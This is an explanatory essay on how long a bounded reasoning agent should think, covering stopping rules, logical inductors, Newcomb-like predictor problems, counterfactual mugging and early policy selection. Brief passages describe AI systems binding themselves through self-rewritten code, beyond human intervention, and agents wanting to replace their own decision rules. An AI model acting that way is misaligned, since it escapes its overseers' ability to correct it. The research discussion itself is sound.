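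They call the one-step rule the *myopic* policy. Whenever it computes again, so does the optimal policy, because the optimal policy can always choose to compute once and then act. But the optimal policy sometimes continues when the myopic policy stops, since changing one's mind often takes more than one piece of evidence. Suppose an agent can take 1/2 for certain or a gamble that yields 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The chance of success is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the gamble as often as it likes, but each simulation reduces its total payoff by 0.005. After one simulated success, the gamble's expected value is 5/9. Another success would raise that to 0.6, and a failure would lower it to 1/2. Neither result would make the sure 1/2 better than the gamble, so the myopic policy stops and takes the gamble. But two failures in a row would make the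 sure 1/2 better, and the chance of finding this out justifies the small loss from further simulations. The optimal policy continues until successes outnumber failures by two, or failures outnumber successes by two.

When the one-step rule recommends stopping, stopping is optimal if the rule would also stop in every state that further computation could lead to. The bet on pi does not meet this condition, because the rule would stop on days 0 to 3 but on day 4 would give up 0.02 for a digit worth 0.2. An agent can therefore use the rule safely if it first checks that no such jump in the value of computing lies ahead.

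Hay and colleagues also limit how long an optimal agent will think. The expected number of computations is at most

(1/c) × ( E[ max_a U_a ] − max_a E[ U_a ] ).

The expression in the large brackets is the value of perfect information, which is what the agent would gain from being told every utility. Thinking can't lead to a better choice than perfect information would, so its gain is at most this value. A plan that loses more utility through time spent thinking than it gains from a better choice is worse than acting at once. In the bet on pi, perfect information is worth 0.2. If each day of thinking loses 0.02, the agent should not plan to think for more than ten days on average. At 0.04 a day, the limit is five days, which is the break-even point again.

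This bound carries over to a logical inductor more easily than the rules do. Provably, no way of choosing an action can yield more than max_a U_a, and the inductor's expected values come to respect what is provable. So if a plan with a deadline has a higher price today than acting at once, its expected length, by today's prices, is at most about [E_n( max_a U_a ) − max_a E_n(U_a)] / c. The agent can compute this bound without forecasting how any price will move. It can therefore sometimes rule out further thinking quickly, though the bound can't show that thinking is worthwhile.

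The limit applies to the average, not to each occasion. In the simulated gamble, two simulations cancel out with probability 4/9 and leave the agent where it started. It then faces the same choice again, because the cost of the earlier simulations can't be recovered. It will still be undecided after 20 simulations about three times in ten thousand, and no number of simulations guarantees that it will have stopped. Some problems do have a firm maximum. If the agent chooses between a known payoff λ and a gamble whose chance of success is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, it will run at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each one. With λ = 0.5 and c = 0.01, the maximum is 22.

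The value of thinking also depends on the agent's other options. Hay and colleagues show that when an option with a known payoff is added to a problem, the agent should keep thinking only if that payoff lies within a certain interval. In the bet on pi, at 0.02 a day, waiting for the digit is worthwhile if the sure payment is between 0.2 and 0.8. Below 0.2 the agent should take the bet immediately, and above 0.8 it should take the sure payment immediately. The known option can even change which computation should come first. In one of their examples, the agent can pay 0.2 to learn the value of either a long shot, worth −1.5 or 1.5, or a safer option, worth 0.25 or 1.75. If the only other choice is poor, it should investigate the long shot first, because learning the safer option's value wouldn't change its choice. If the other choice is worth about 1, it should investigate the safer option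 first. So the agent can't decide what to think about by scoring each computation separately and picking the highest score.

Hay and colleagues compared policies on problems with 25 gambles. As they lowered the penalty for computation, the one-step rule soon stopped improving, because it quickly reached positions where no single simulation could change its choice. A "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further simulations as long as they all concern the same gamble, did much better and still takes little time to compute. They also added a stopping rule to Pachi, a strong Go program. The program moved as soon as the estimated value of another simulated game fell below a threshold, and it saved its unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations a move, it won 64 percent of its games against the original version.

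In 2006, the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson and two colleagues tested a similar, partly short-sighted rule on people. The agent in their model repeatedly compares blocks of investigation of different lengths, assuming each time that it will act once the block it chooses is finished. In laboratory tasks where people had to spend money or time to get information, this model matched their behaviour more closely than the fully optimal policy did wherever the two differed. The best-fixed-day rule has the same form if the agent reapplies it every morning.

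### Thinking about how long to think

All of these rules need computation too, and an agent that counts the computation it uses for thinking should count this as well. It then has to decide how long to spend deciding how long to think, and so on without end. Savage suspected in 1954 that any formal treatment of calculation as an act would run into such a regress. In 1967 he asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking. He was inclined to believe that doing so would lead to paradox, but he could not show it.

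In a 1991 paper whose title begins "How to Decide How to Decide How to", the economist Barton Lipman showed that under certain conditions one can combine the whole hierarchy into a single problem that includes the questions about how to solve it. Once the agent chooses in that problem, it has no further level to consider. An optimal amount of thought can therefore be a coherent idea, but Lipman's result does not make that amount any easier to find.

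A logical inductor has a more practical answer, because it prices claims about the digit of pi and claims about its own later choices together, as claims about what programs output. The computation that gives the agent day n's price for the bet also gives it a price for "choose on day n + 5". If it doubts the second price, it can think for another day, which is the option it is already pricing. The question "should I think more about whether to think more?" therefore becomes whether to wait a day.

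The inductor removes the need for a separate theory at each level, but the agent still depends on a starting point that its prices had no part in choosing. Somebody had to run the inductor up to day n and settle on a list of candidate days. The prices of claims about the agent's own future choices may also be poor on the day they matter, since the market does not concentrate on them.

Hay and colleagues address the regress by estimating how much computation it takes to find the optimal policy. For their simplest problem, the time needed is proportional to 1/c². They conclude that finding the policy is worthwhile if each computation uses a lot of resources, as large simulations do, or if the decision is critical. Russell and others proposed a standard called *bounded optimality*, which moves the problem to the designer. The designer looks for the program that would do best on the given machine,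 and the program itself need not work out whether its thinking is worthwhile. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that designing such a program is hard in general, and that the designer may then face the same puzzles of self-reference.

Pollock's *Against Optimality* goes further. It uses the example of a rover on a largely unknown planet to argue that one cannot rank the rover's plans by expected value, because plans differ in scope and interact with plans already adopted. *Plans And Decisions* (Pollock 2005) accordingly describes decision-making as a process that never ends and has no precise target. This is sensible advice for a rover, which can set off on a decent plan and improve it on the way. It helps less with the bet on pi, where the agent cannot revise its choice after taking the sure payment.

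### Learning from a track record

The agent may also try different amounts of thinking and see how they turn out, instead of forecasting the value of thought. The bounded agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, mentioned in the discussion of exploration, are suited to this. They face a sequence of decision problems and get a reward between 0 and 1 in each. Their options can include "think for k days, then choose", with a penalty for the k days subtracted from the reward. Oesterheld and colleagues do not discuss such options, but their definitions and theorems still apply.

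In each round t the agent makes a choice and an estimate e_t of the reward r_t that it will get. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a reward h_t. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in a round if h_t > e_t, that is, if the hypothesis promises more than the agent expects. A *test* is a round in which the agent does what the hypothesis recommends, and the hypothesis's record is the sum of r_t − h_t over a set of tests. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* then meets two conditions:

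- its average overestimate, (1/T) × Σ (e_t − r_t) over the first T rounds, is at most zero in the limit;
- for every hypothesis in a given class, either it rejects the hypothesis only finitely often, or the hypothesis's record, taken at the rounds of rejection, goes to minus infinity.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take a sure 0.6 or bet on a new digit of pi, which it can learn by thinking for five days at 0.02 a day. Thinking yields 0.9 if the digit is odd and 0.5 if it is even, or 0.7 on average. If the agent always takes the 0.6 immediately, the first condition prevents its estimates from averaging more than 0.6 in the long run, so it keeps rejecting the hypothesis "think for five days, and expect 0.69". The second condition allows this only if the agent also keeps testing the hypothesis and the hypothesis's record falls without limit. But each test adds 0.01 to the record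 on average, so the record rises unless the agent somehow picks rounds with even digits for its tests. The agent therefore breaks the second condition. To satisfy it, the agent must sooner or later expect at least 0.69 in nearly every round, and by the first condition it must then earn at least that much on average.

The general theorem covers options whose rewards are unpredictable in the same sense as digits of pi. In the limit, the agent's average reward will be at least the average reward of such an option. A companion theorem covers options with a guaranteed reward, such as the sure 0.6.

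This approach has advantages over pricing one's own later choices. The agent does not need to trust a forecast of its later prices or rely on the continuity of its later decision. It learns the value of thinking for five days from the rounds in which it did so, whether it spent them running a logical inductor, calculating the digit directly or using some other method. An adaptive plan, such as "think for two days and go on if the computation is a short one", can be an option in its own right.

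The agent does need a limit on how long it can choose to think. If a hypothesis recommends thinking until a proof arrives, and the sentence has no proof, the first test never ends and the agent never reaches another round. Testing a finite option may also reduce its reward. As long as the agent keeps rejecting "think for twenty days, and expect 0.9", it has to keep testing it, and each test brings 0.4 instead of 0.7.

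Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or as much of it as its wealth allows. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and collects the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for the i-th hypothesis in round n, so that all of them get repeated chances. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it evaluates, because no agent that runs within their time limit can satisfy the definition for all of them (unless it almost always expects the maximum reward or has no real choice).

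With this allowance, a track record may also accumulate very slowly. Suppose "take the sure payment, and expect 0.6" is the first hypothesis on the list, so it can always bid 0.6. If "think for five days, and expect 0.69" is second, it can outbid the first from about the sixth round. If it is tenth, its allowance adds up to 0.6 only after about 6 × 10^25 rounds. Other schedules are faster, but with any of them the useful hypothesis may come late on the list.

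Oesterheld and colleagues say their theory concerns learning in the long run, so an agent that meets the definition need not bet sensibly on a digit of pi at the outset. They also state that no theory can tell us, for every problem, how best to use, say, ten hours on a particular computer. Their theory therefore guarantees nothing about an agent that must decide only once how long to think.

The agents are also myopic in a different way from the one-step rule, because they try to maximize reward in the present round regardless of the effect on later rounds. If spending twenty days on one question makes the agent miss the next three questions, that loss does not appear in the record for "think for twenty days" unless the penalty for each day of thinking includes it.

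## When a predictor makes further thinking a disadvantage

So far, the only drawback of thinking longer has been the time and computation it uses. The argument that waiting without a penalty never has negative value assumed that formulas fix each action's payoff in advance. That assumption fails when a predictor forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs based on the forecast. How long the agent thinks then affects what the predictor can foresee, so the agent may do worse by thinking longer even if there is no penalty for it.

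### A predictor that has thought for less time

The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent facing a transparent box with 1,000 dollars in it and an opaque box. The agent can take either the opaque box or both. A predictor has already put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The predictor is very accurate but may not be perfect. Taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box holds. Yet agents that take only the opaque box nearly always leave with 1,000,000 dollars, while agents that take both nearly always leave with 1,000.

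Gary Drescher proposed a variant, *Agent Simulates Predictor*, in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides, while the agent can simulate the predictor in full. In proof-based versions, the predictor makes up for its lack of computing power with stronger axioms. Demski points out in his post on policy selection that logical inductors need only one measure of power, computing time, because an inductor with enough of it learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems. In his version, the predictor therefore runs the inductor for fewer days than the agent does.

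Suppose the agent first faces the choice on day n. The predictor runs the inductor to day p and fills the opaque box according to that day's price for "the agent takes one box". It might put in $1 million if the price is at least 0.95, or $1 million times the price. The agent can choose on day n, or think until day m and choose then, where n < p < m. The days are stages of thinking, so the predictor may have filled the box long before the agent started to think.

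By day m the agent has passed day p, so it can look up the price the predictor used and work out what the box contains. If the box holds the million, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. If the box is empty, taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing. An agent that follows LIDT on day m therefore takes both. The predictor cannot follow the agent's thinking as far as day m, but over a long series of such problems the agent makes the same choice every time, so the price of "the agent takes one box" falls towards zero. The box is then empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

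An agent that settles on one box on day n gets the million. If day p is far enough after day n, the predictor has time to rerun the calculation that led to the agent's choice.

| What the agent does | Price of "one box" on day p | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Settles on one box on day n | near 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Settles on both boxes on day n | near 0 | 1,000 |
| Thinks until day m, then follows LIDT | near 0 | 1,000 |

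If day n's prices are accurate about these outcomes, the value of waiting is 1,000 − 1,000,000, or −999,000 dollars. Although the agent isn't charged for thinking, it would pay almost a million dollars to be prevented from thinking further.

The agent needs evidence from exploration to price the first row correctly. Unlike the predictor in Garrabrant's earlier Newcomb-like case, this one can work out whether the agent's exploration clause fired on day n, so an agent that takes one box as an experiment finds the million in it.

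This is consistent with the theorems about an inductor's trust in its later prices, which concern the value of one variable on two days. The payoff of taking one box on day n and the payoff of taking one box on day m are different variables, because the predictor responds to the day on which the agent acts.

The best early choice depends on how the predictor fills the box. With a cutoff of 0.95, the agent earns nearly 50 dollars more on average by taking one box with a probability just above 0.95, and both boxes otherwise, than by always taking one box. If the amount in the box is proportional to the price, the agent should always take one box, because each percentage point of probability it gives to taking both boxes loses it 10,000 dollars and gains it 10.

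Demski has a similar example without boxes. A creator examines an agent's code and will run it only if the agent would predictably plant flowers. Planting flowers has a downside for the agent, but the agent prefers it to never existing. An agent that first makes sure it exists, and then asks whether planting flowers is worthwhile, will decide not to plant them. The creator can foresee this and will not run the agent.

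### Stopping while the predictor can still follow

In a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, Demski considers whether the agent could notice the danger while it is thinking and stop in time. He uses a proof-based version of the problem, in which the predictor, Omega, has a limited time to look for a proof that the agent takes one box, and fills the box if it finds one. Omega uses Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The agent uses Peano arithmetic alone but has far more time.

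If the agent had much less time than Omega, it would do well, because it could reason that if it takes one box, there is a short proof that it does, so Omega will find the proof and fill the box. Ideally, an agent with more time would conclude partway through its thinking that it should stop now and take one box, because Omega will be able to prove that it does. If it goes on thinking, Omega won't be able to prove this, and the agent will lose the million.

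This argument works only if the agent is at a point early enough to prove that Omega would still be able to follow its choice, but late enough to see that the proofs Omega has time for do not lead to false conclusions. Otherwise the agent cannot rule out getting the money from both boxes.

Demski thinks such a point is very unlikely to exist, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Roughly, a short proof that "if this claim has a short proof, it is true" leads to a short proof of the claim itself. The agent therefore cannot quickly establish, in general, that Omega's short proofs are reliable. By the time it has checked them at length, it has thought too long for Omega to predict it.

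He thinks a logical inductor quite likely does have such a point. It does not need to prove that the predictor is reliable, because it can learn to trust a stronger reasoner to a limited extent, as it learns other patterns. Its prices may reflect that trust well before day p. But this is a conjecture, and the theorems that support it are asymptotic, so an agent could not use them to determine on a particular day whether it had reached the window or already passed it.

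One reader of the post concluded from this that, in general, an agent can use an early decision to postpone the question but cannot move a late decision to an earlier time. This favours making the first decision as soon as the agent's prices are good enough to make it sensibly, even if that decision is to think more.

### Is taking both boxes a mistake?

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies agents through learning theory, doubts that the slow predictor is a fair test. In an exchange with Demski, she distinguished predictors that learn from the agent's choices from those that only analyse its code. If the predictor learns from past choices, the agent will find out that taking one box for long enough leads the predictor to fill it, and will settle on taking one. If the predictor ignores what the agent does, the agent will settle on taking both, and Kosoy saw nothing wrong with that. She once joked about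 a "predictor" that consists of a single instruction to defect, with a note explaining that it defects only because it knows the agent will. Such a program predicts nothing, and an agent that cooperated with it would lose.

Demski agreed that an agent should ignore a predictor that is weak enough, but he did not accept that learning over repeated rounds was the whole answer. An agent that cares little about later rounds, or expects this to be its last problem of the kind, has no incentive to build a record. It therefore takes both boxes, and a predictor with modest computing power can foresee this. An agent that predictably took one box would do better even in that single round.

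Kosoy replied that one cannot easily assume both that the agent is far more powerful than the predictor and that the predictor is right the first time, because a much more powerful agent could calculate the prediction and do the opposite. She also asked how the agent could know the predictor was reliable without learning this from similar encounters, which would teach it to take one box anyway.

Demski answered that the agent could make itself unpredictable but has no reason to. His main point was that deliberation takes time. LIDT spends all its time calculating probabilities and chooses only at the end, so it does make sense to say that such an agent cannot predictably take one box. An agent that can commit while it is still refining its probabilities could do so early enough for a slow predictor to see. To learn when committing early is useful, it could spend the first part of its thinking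 time on randomly chosen smaller problems of the same kind. If it worked out the advantage of committing early only after the predictor could no longer predict it, its best choice would probably be to take both boxes.

Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and described a setting in which her own kind of agent would learn the same thing. The agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a predictor that sees its state at the start of each round and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that requires too much computation for the predictor. The agent can learn that the predictor will cooperate if the agent cooperates and runs no such programs, and it will then deliberately avoid them.

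The dispute therefore depends on whether the predictor would respond to an early decision. If its forecast would be the same whatever the agent did, the agent loses nothing by waiting and is right to take both boxes. A predictor that runs a logical inductor past day n can respond, so an agent facing one has a reason to stop thinking.

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent does badly because it learns the prediction. An agent can also do badly because it learns a mathematical fact. In counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars and gives nothing in return. If it lands the other way, Omega gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid if asked. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin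 with a digit of pi. For example, Omega might ask for the 100 dollars if the digit is odd and give the 10,000 dollars, on the same condition, if it is even.

On day n, the agent cannot calculate the digit and gives "odd" a price of 0.5. A policy of paying when asked is then worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Suppose the agent waits until day m, when it knows the digit, and finds that it is odd. Paying would now lose it 100 dollars with no possible benefit, so it refuses. Omega can foresee that the agent would refuse, so it pays nothing when the digit is even. An agent that leaves the choice to day m can therefore expect nothing at all, and on day n it would pay any amount up to 4,950 dollars for a device that forced its later self to hand over the money.

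*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* illustrates this with an AI that writes its own successor. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to, and the successor's winnings will go to the AI. The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay when asked. Having it pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins 10,000 dollars if the digit has one parity and loses 100 dollars if it has the other. An AI that would accept that bet should therefore write a successor that pays, even though the successor will know that paying gains it nothing.

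The puzzle is harder to define with a digit of pi than with a coin, because a coin could have landed the other way but an even digit could not have been odd. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* tries to get around this by having Omega edit the agent's program, replacing any calculation of whether the digit is odd with the answer "yes", and see whether the edited program pays. One commenter objected that there is no objective fact about what an agent would do if a digit of pi were different, just as there is none about what it would do if 1 were even, so the result depends on how Omega edits the program. The objection is stronger for a logical inductor, because its traders may calculate digits of pi by many methods, some heavily disguised, and Omega would have to find and change them all.

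The puzzle does not need the editing. On an early day, before anyone can calculate the digit, Omega works out the probability q that the agent will pay given that the digit is odd. Once the digit is known, Omega pays the agent 10,000 dollars with probability q if it is even, and asks the agent for 100 dollars if it is odd. If Omega can foresee a policy of paying, the early agent still values that policy at 4,950 dollars, and the later agent still gains by refusing.

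Some thinking remains useful even here. Suppose Omega pays 2 dollars if the digit is even and asks for 1 if it is odd, and a partial calculation would give the agent a clue that is equally likely to make "even" 75 percent or 25 percent probable. If the agent ignores the clue and always pays, it expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 dollars. If it pays only after the favourable clue, it expects 0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = 0.625 dollars. The agent should therefore look at the clue, provided that Omega keeps the clue fixed when it considers what the agent would do if the digit were odd. If Omega changes the clue along with the digit, the agent should settle its policy before looking.

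Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game with the same structure. Alice gets a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob does best by stating his true belief. If Alice sees a low card, showing it brings her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar on every high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents each time. Before looking, she would like to commit to never showing the card, but after seeing a low one, she would rather show it.

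### Garrabrant's second obstacle

The general problem is the second of Garrabrant's two obstacles for LIDT. The agent again chooses between 5 and 10 dollars, already knowing a random bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predictor runs a much more powerful inductor than the agent's but learns b only much later. If b is 1, the agent gets a large extra reward, provided the predictor expects it would take the 5 if b were 0.

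Let the extra reward be 100 dollars. The best policy is to take the 5 when b is 0 and the 10 when b is 1, which yields 5 or 110 dollars, or 57.50 on average. An agent that follows LIDT always takes the 10 and gets only 10 dollars. When b is 0, it takes the 10 because the extra reward is out of reach. When b is 1, it takes the 10 because it cannot affect what it would have done if b were 0.

The problem arises because the agent acts on something it knows and the predictor does not. Better prediction would not help, because the predictor can already foresee when the agent will explore. In Garrabrant's setting the agent knows random bits, but a digit it has had time to calculate would have the same effect. He compares the case to poker, and to a person who behaves the same way whether or not they have a secret, despite some social drawbacks, so that they can keep a secret when they have one.

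Garrabrant is more concerned that such an agent would want to replace its own decision rule. Before it learns b, it can foresee that it will take the 10 in either case, and it would prefer to commit to taking the 5 if b is 0. When payoffs did not depend on predictions, by contrast, an agent could be content to leave its choices to its later prices. A Bayesian agent can solve the problem by going back to the probabilities it had before learning b and using them to choose a policy. A logical inductor has no comparable starting point, because its early prices are worse than its later ones and may be very bad.

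### Commitment races

With several agents of this kind, each may want to settle its choice before the others do. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, without regard to how the situation came about. Such agents give in to credible threats and make threats when they expect the other side to give in. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other must either swerve or crash. Each agent learns about the others through its own thinking, so its choice depends on which commitments it has learned about by then, not on which were made first in clock time.

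This gives each agent a reason to commit before it has thought for long. Let winning be worth 1, swerving −1 and a crash −10. Suppose the agent believes that if it keeps thinking, the other driver will commit and it will have to swerve, so waiting is worth −1. If it commits now, it believes it will crash with probability r, because the other driver may have already committed without its knowledge, and will otherwise win. Committing is then worth (1 − r) − 10r = 1 − 11r, which is better than waiting whenever r is below 2/11, or about 0.18. Two agents that both put r at 0.1 will both commit, and each will get −10. More thought might have shown each agent that the other was reasoning in the same way, but each had judged that waiting was worse than committing.

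This can happen even if the agents aren't reckless. Kokotajlo imagines two agents that, after a little thought, each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair division. When they meet years later, their commitments require them to fight each other. To the objection that intelligent agents would foresee this, he replies that they do want to learn more before taking drastic steps, but the pressure to commit makes them take those steps earlier than would otherwise be best, when they may not yet be wise enough to see the danger. He wasn't certain the problem was large, but he was especially concerned about AI systems, which could make a commitment binding by rewriting their own code.

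*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI (2025)* describes how trying to make AI agents more trustworthy could create this risk. Agents that can bind themselves would cooperate more easily, but their commitments are credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. Rival parties may then make incompatible commitments.

A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, an essay by Martín Soto, favours agents that always act on what they calculate but respond to ordinary observations by following a policy chosen beforehand, because this never discourages clear thinking. Such an agent would lose at counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, but the commenter expects such cases to be rare and thinks the agent could often handle them by committing in advance. Soto replies that bargaining may often produce equivalent cases, and that other agents may not give up the chance to exploit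 an agent that acts on everything it works out. Committing in advance does not remove the problem either, because the agent has to commit before it has thought much, and the commitment may be a bad one.

Soto also doesn't expect greater intelligence alone to settle the matter. Greater capability makes it easier for a system to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. He thinks bargaining with equally capable agents is more like playing against a copy, because better reasoning helps each side find ways to cooperate and also ways to get a larger share.

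In the same discussion, Yudkowsky says a rational agent should never have to avoid information unless another agent is set on punishing it for knowing. The rational agent can learn whatever it likes and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts this, but says that the earlier self must then decide which later discoveries may influence the choice, and that no rule for deciding this is right for every set of beliefs the agent might have. An agent that runs a logical inductor has to make that decision using prices from an early day.

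## Settling a policy early and thinking afterwards

An agent can use an early day's prices to decide how it will respond to later ones, and then go on thinking. Demski calls this policy selection. A policy is a program that takes the prices of day n as input and outputs an action. "Take one box, whatever the prices are" is a policy, and so is LIDT. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. Run the inductor to an early day e(n), long before day n.
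2. Use that day's prices to choose the policy with the highest expected utility.
3. Run the inductor on to day n, give its prices to the chosen policy, and take the action that comes out.

Write m for e(n), and Π_n for the list of policies available on problem n. Then

best_n = the policy p in Π_n with the largest E_m( U(x) | e(x) = m and policy(x) = p ),

policy_n = a random member of Π_n if the agent explores, and best_n otherwise,

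A_n = policy_n(P_n).

The first formula uses x because n may be too large for the early prices to cover. Demski suggests a logarithm for e(n). If it is the logarithm to base 2, rounded down, the early day for problem 1,000,000 is day 19, when the inductor may not yet have prices for any sentence that mentions 1,000,000. The agent therefore estimates how well a policy would do on an unspecified problem x whose early day is also 19, which could be any problem from 524,288 to 1,048,575. The policy can still treat these problems differently, because it runs on day n, when the inductor has prices for sentences about problem n.

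The list of policies has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best policy, but it has to grow slowly. If it grew too fast, the estimates for most policies would be poor, and the agent would tend to pick an overvalued one. Traders can correct this if they have time to go through the list. Suppose the chosen policy always looks worth 0.80 and always yields 0.70. A trader may be unable to tell which policy the agent will choose, but it can find every policy valued within 0.05 of the highest and bet that each will do worse than its price. It gets its money back on the policies the agent does not use and profits on the one it does. Demski did not work out how slow the growth must be, but he thinks some rate quite likely works.

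Exploration works differently here than in LIDT. The agent explores over policies at moments that can't be predicted from the prices of day m, so those prices are based on evidence about every policy on the list. But anyone who runs the inductor well past day m can work out whether the agent is exploring. *Predictable Exploration* proposes this as a way to avoid the drawbacks of both foreseen and unforeseen exploration, since an agent that uses two days can explore in a way that is unpredictable from its early prices but still predictable to the predictor.

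Exploring over policies also matters in games. An agent that predictably cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma gives the other player a reason to defect. Under a policy called NicerBot, the agent instead cooperates with a probability slightly above its price for the other player's cooperation, so the other player gains by being likely to cooperate. But a shrewd opponent can defect until the agent learns to use a more generous policy.

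### How much later thinking to use

Policy selection splits the question of how long to think into two questions, how long to think before settling on a policy and how far that policy should depend on what the agent works out afterwards. The agent can use its early prices to answer the second. In the odd-or-even bet on a digit of pi, the policy "take the bet if its price on day n is above 0.6, and otherwise take the sure payment" looks better at the early prices than always taking the sure payment, so the agent chooses according to its later prices. In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the policy of paying whatever the later prices are looks best at the early prices, so the agent pays even though it knows the digit by then.

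In this basic scheme, the agent's builder still sets day n, and thinking longer does not lower the payoff. Demski also sketches an extension to sequences of decisions, in which one policy responds to a series of observations that may include the inductor's prices at successive stages. If "wait" were one of the actions and each day of waiting lowered the payoff, a stopping rule would be one of the policies. The agent could then use the early prices to compare it with the others, but not to judge whether the early day itself was well chosen.

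The method handles both main predictor problems if the early day is early enough. In Newcomb's problem, when the predictor has less computing power than the agent, the agent takes one box if the predictor has time to rerun the calculation that selects the policy. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays if the inductor can't work out the digit by day e(n). The agent also avoids the trap in the 5-and-10 problem, because exploration eventually makes its early prices for taking the 10 accurate.

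Demski also applies the method to XOR blackmail. A predictor foresees whether a rare disaster will strike the agent and whether the agent would pay on receiving a certain letter. It sends the letter if exactly one of these is true. An agent that decides after reading the letter may reason that if it pays, there must be no disaster, and so pay. Suppose the disaster has a probability of 1 percent and the letter demands 1,000 dollars. On the early day, the agent can see that the disaster is equally likely whatever its policy. If its policy is to pay, it gets the letter in the 99 percent of cases without a disaster and loses 990 dollars on average, so it chooses not to pay.

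Policy selection is less reliable in the example where a creator runs the agent only if it would plant flowers. It gets this example right if, on the early day, the agent does not yet know that it exists. But a designer might reasonably give the inductor axioms about the agent or data from the agent's senses, from which the agent could infer almost at once that it exists. It would then see no reason to plant the flowers.

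### How early is early enough?

If the early day e(n) comes too soon, the agent chooses its policy using bad prices, and if it comes too late, the prices already reflect the facts to which the policy should not have responded. The table assumes an inductor whose prices are poor before day 100 and good afterwards. It compares three choices of e(n) by how soon they give sensible policies and by whether the agent pays in a counterfactual mugging when n is large.

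| Early day e(n) | First problem with an early day of 100 or later | Pays if the digit is computable on day n/10? | Pays if it is computable on day ∛n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/2 | 200 | no | no |
| √n | 10,000 | yes | no |
| log₂ n | about 1.3 × 10^30 | yes | yes |

A slower-growing e(n) eventually solves more of these problems, but takes longer to reach sensible policies for any of them. Demski considers this a real trade-off. To pay when the digit is easy to compute, an agent has to give weight to possibilities that a little more thought would rule out. He calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing e(n). He offers no principled way to choose it and would be surprised if one existed, but he would also be surprised if nothing formal could be said about where the best trade-off lies.

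Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide what to do as soon as it detected one. Demski answered that the inductor's initial prices would be too poor for the agent to detect muggings or choose a response. In general, the agent also has to ask how its action should depend on each piece of information, which is what choosing a policy means, rather than simply sort information into facts to use and facts to ignore.

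Years later, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed adding an even earlier stage. The agent would run the inductor to day e(e(n)), use those prices to determine how the prices of day e(n) would be used to choose the policy, and then continue to day n as before. With the base-2 logarithm and n = 2^100, the prices of day 6 would determine how the prices of day 100 were used to choose a policy for day 2^100. Demski preferred to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent's policy should depend on. Depending on its direction, an error could hand control of an AI to entities that, by our lights, do not exist, or forfeit cooperation with distant agents who reason in similar ways.

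Soto, who had worked with Demski on the problem and tried such layered schemes, replied to Ngo that extra layers do not remove the trade-off. They protect better against learning something harmful, but the earliest layer makes sillier decisions. How fast e(n) should grow remains undecided. Soto argued that no general solution can exist, because prices are chaotic when the inductor has taken in too little information, and the harmful knowledge arrives when it has taken in too much. To stop at the right point, the agent would need to know which information it wants to use. It could know that only if it had already thought at length or happened to start with the right beliefs. Soto concluded that researchers have to study the kinds of problem an agent will meet and the beliefs humans start from.

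The argument for deciding early is that an early decision can defer to a later one, but not the reverse. An agent with sensible early prices can choose the policy "do whatever looks best on day n" whenever that is better, but an agent with bad early prices may fail to choose it when it should, and so bind itself to something worse.

In the discussion of his essay, Soto adds that agents with different early beliefs will fix different policies and may then fail to coordinate. He suspects that agents that commit early do worse on average in complicated environments, partly because an early belief can block the evidence that would correct it. One commenter defended *open-minded updatelessness*, in which an agent still judges policies from an early standpoint but may add hypotheses it had not thought of at the time. The commenter argued that if the agent has specific reasons to expect harm from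 keeping to its policy, stopping will already be the better choice by its own standard. Without such reasons, it would be arbitrary to assume that harm is likely. Soto thinks such proposals help find the safer commitments but don't remove the trade-off.

### A method without an early day

*Asymptotic decision theory* aims to get the benefit of an early commitment without choosing an early day. The agent has a finite list of strategies and a finite list of *embedders*, which are functions that take a strategy and return the payoff an agent with that strategy would get. For Newcomb's problem with a slow predictor, a suitable embedder puts the strategy both in the agent's place and in the predictor's forecast, so "always take one box" yields far more than "always take both".

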